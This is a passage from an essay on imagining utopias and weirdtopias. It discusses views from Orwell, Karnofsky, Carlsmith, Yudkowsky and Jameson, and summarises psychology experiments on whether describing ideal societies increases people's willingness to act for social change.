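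Orwell didn't conclude that socialists should give up. He thought they were fighting for a world in which people loved one another instead of cheating and killing one another. They wanted that world as a first step, and he thought that trying to foresee in detail what would come next only confused matters. So he had a picture of a sort, but it was of how people would treat each other, not of their houses or pastimes.

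Karnofsky, who arranged utopias on a scale from conservative to radical, worries about the opposite effect, that people may stop believing in a wonderful future and care only about nearer goals if every description of one sounds unappealing. He admits that he can't imagine a utopia very effectively himself, but he is convinced that people could build one gradually, and calls this a rational "faith in the unseen". His evidence is past progress, which also came in small steps, so his faith will seem less rational to anyone who doubts that those steps were progress.

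Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, distinguishes two ways of imagining utopia. A concrete utopia has specific contents, often on a human scale. One of his friends, for example, hopes to sit on a pile of pizza and play video games. A sublime utopia emphasises how far the future would exceed our understanding. Carlsmith thinks concrete utopias are too small. He borrows an example from Bostrom, in which great apes discuss whether to evolve into humans. The apes correctly list plenty of bananas as an advantage, but miss nearly everything that matters about being human.

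Sublime utopias risk having no content. "Union with God in perfect love" is less parochial than a heaven full of hymns, but it also gives people less to look forward to. Carlsmith suggests starting instead from the best moments of an actual life. Most people can remember an hour of love or joy that seemed more vivid than ordinary life. He argues that such hours prove life can be at least that good, and that it could presumably be much better, since the human brain is nowhere near any physical limit. He expects a real utopia to be strange, but he thinks someone who fully understood it would recognise in it what had moved them in those moments.

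This is the most persuasive way of hoping for something one can't describe, because almost everyone has the evidence. It is less clear that more of the same would always be better. A man whose happiest hour was spent over a glass of wine with an old friend can't tell from that memory whether ten thousand glasses would be better. Carlsmith admits that our values might be too limited for us to care about having the vast amounts of experience he imagines. He also expects that we would recognize utopia if we understood it, which would rule out some good societies that would never move us, however well we understood them. He thinks the main task now is to protect the possibility of utopia rather than design it, and that this means living and working in the present.

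Yudkowsky went further in "Seduced by Imagination" (2009), another of the Fun Theory essays. After weeks of explaining why the heavens Orwell complained about are so dreary, he warned readers not to use those lessons to invent an irresistible one. He argued that our information about the future is weak, so an honest view of it should be vague. He worried more about the emotional effects. A person can't live in an imagined future, and dwelling on one may leave her less energy for the life she has. He thought it healthier to compare the present with the past and see how much has improved. This is a strange position for someone who had just asked his readers to write utopias, though a three-line comment is unlikely to have the effect he feared.

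The American literary critic Fredric Jameson argues that utopias are useful because they fail. In *Archaeologies of the Future* (2005) and earlier essays, he says that a utopia shows us the limits of our imagination, and that those limits come from the society we live in. In *Utopia*, for example, More imagined a country without private property, where people made chamber pots out of gold, but he also gave it slaves, and wives who kneel before their husbands to confess their faults. A modern reader can see the limits of More's imagination, and may begin to wonder about the limits of her own.

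This is a rather weak reason to plan. Noticing that I can't imagine a good society beyond a certain point doesn't make me want to build one. But it does give weirdtopias a better use than predicting the future, because a writer who fails to invent one has found a moral view she can't yet think beyond.

### Experiments on imagined societies

Psychologists can partly answer whether imagining the future influences what people do. In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked 595 people in eight studies to imagine society in 2050 after a particular change, such as success against climate change, looser abortion laws, legal marijuana or more power for a religious group. Participants said how they thought that society would differ from today's, for example in crime, technology, and people's character and values. The researchers then compared these answers with the actions participants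 would support now, such as voting for a Muslim politician.

The only expectation that consistently and independently predicted support for a change was that it would lead to a society of warmer, more moral people. Expected crime, poverty and scientific progress mattered little once the psychologists took this into account. Hanson, in the blog post *What About The Future Matters?*, found the result sad, since people in 2050 will care about much besides being nice. He also disliked the statistics and pointed out that half of the changes were about religion. Support might instead cause the expectation, because someone who already supports legal marijuana may expect it to have good effects.

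Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, tested cause and effect more directly. They divided 201 Americans into four groups and had three of them describe their own ideal society. Those three groups said they were more willing to act for social change than the fourth group (4.76 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation) and less satisfied with their present society (2.61 against 3.18).

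In a further experiment with 197 people, describing utopia first and present society second had the same kind of effect as describing utopia alone. People who described them in the reverse order were no more willing to act than people who had not thought about utopia at all.

This work gives Yudkowsky's warning mixed support. In surveys of 341 people in the United States and Britain, those keenest on thinking about ideal societies were also keenest on escaping into daydreams. But in both experiments, writing about a utopia did not make participants noticeably more escapist. The surveys may show only that some people enjoy imagining things. However, participants spent about five minutes on their utopias, and Yudkowsky was worried about people who spend years.

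The experiments recorded only what people said they would do, and a participant who has just described an ideal society may feel she should sound public-spirited. Fernando and colleagues also calculate that experiments of this size had only a 56% chance of detecting an effect on willingness to act slightly smaller than the one they found.

The content of the utopia seems to matter too. *Greens or Space Invaders*, by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, asked participants to imagine one of two cities. The green city had clean energy, plenty of wildlife and just enough for everybody. In the science-fiction city, robots met almost every need and everyone was rich. In the first study, with 124 people, neither city made participants more eager for change on average. The more participants liked the green city, the more eager they were for change and the more likely they were to give part of a $1 bonus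 to an environmental charity. Liking the science-fiction city made no clear difference. The green city result may only reflect that people who already care about the environment like green cities and give to environmental charities. But in a second study of 288 people, those who imagined the green city reported stronger intentions to help the environment than those who imagined the other city or an ordinary day.

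The psychologists' explanation is that people thought they could help create the green city, but that scientists would have to build the other one. If that is correct, the prospect of superhuman intelligence is unlikely to motivate people, because they may expect machines to do the work. The vaguest sublime utopia would have the same problem unless somebody also told people what they could do now.

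Later research has not settled how strong these effects are. In *Visioning Sustainable Futures* (2024), reading about an ecological society in 2050 made people more willing to act and more confident that acting would help. In *What could be?*, however, Bird and colleagues found that utopian thinking made supporters of climate justice less exhausted but didn't affect their collective action. *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics*, a 2025 review, concludes that imagining the future consistently motivates people around the world, though researchers from the original studies helped write it.

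None of these experiments asked participants to imagine a future that was good but strange to them. The science-fiction city and the ecological ones were all meant to be attractive. A second review, *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action*, finds that people are more likely to act if they view the imagined world positively, which someone meeting a weirdtopia for the first time would not. The work of Bain and colleagues comes closest to a test, since some participants presumably disapproved of looser abortion laws or of a religious group gaining power. Those futures might have offended them, but a single changed law would hardly have seemed strange. If warmth and honesty matter as much for stranger societies, a visitor to the world of secret science might care more about whether the people who run its initiations are kind than about how frightening the initiations are.
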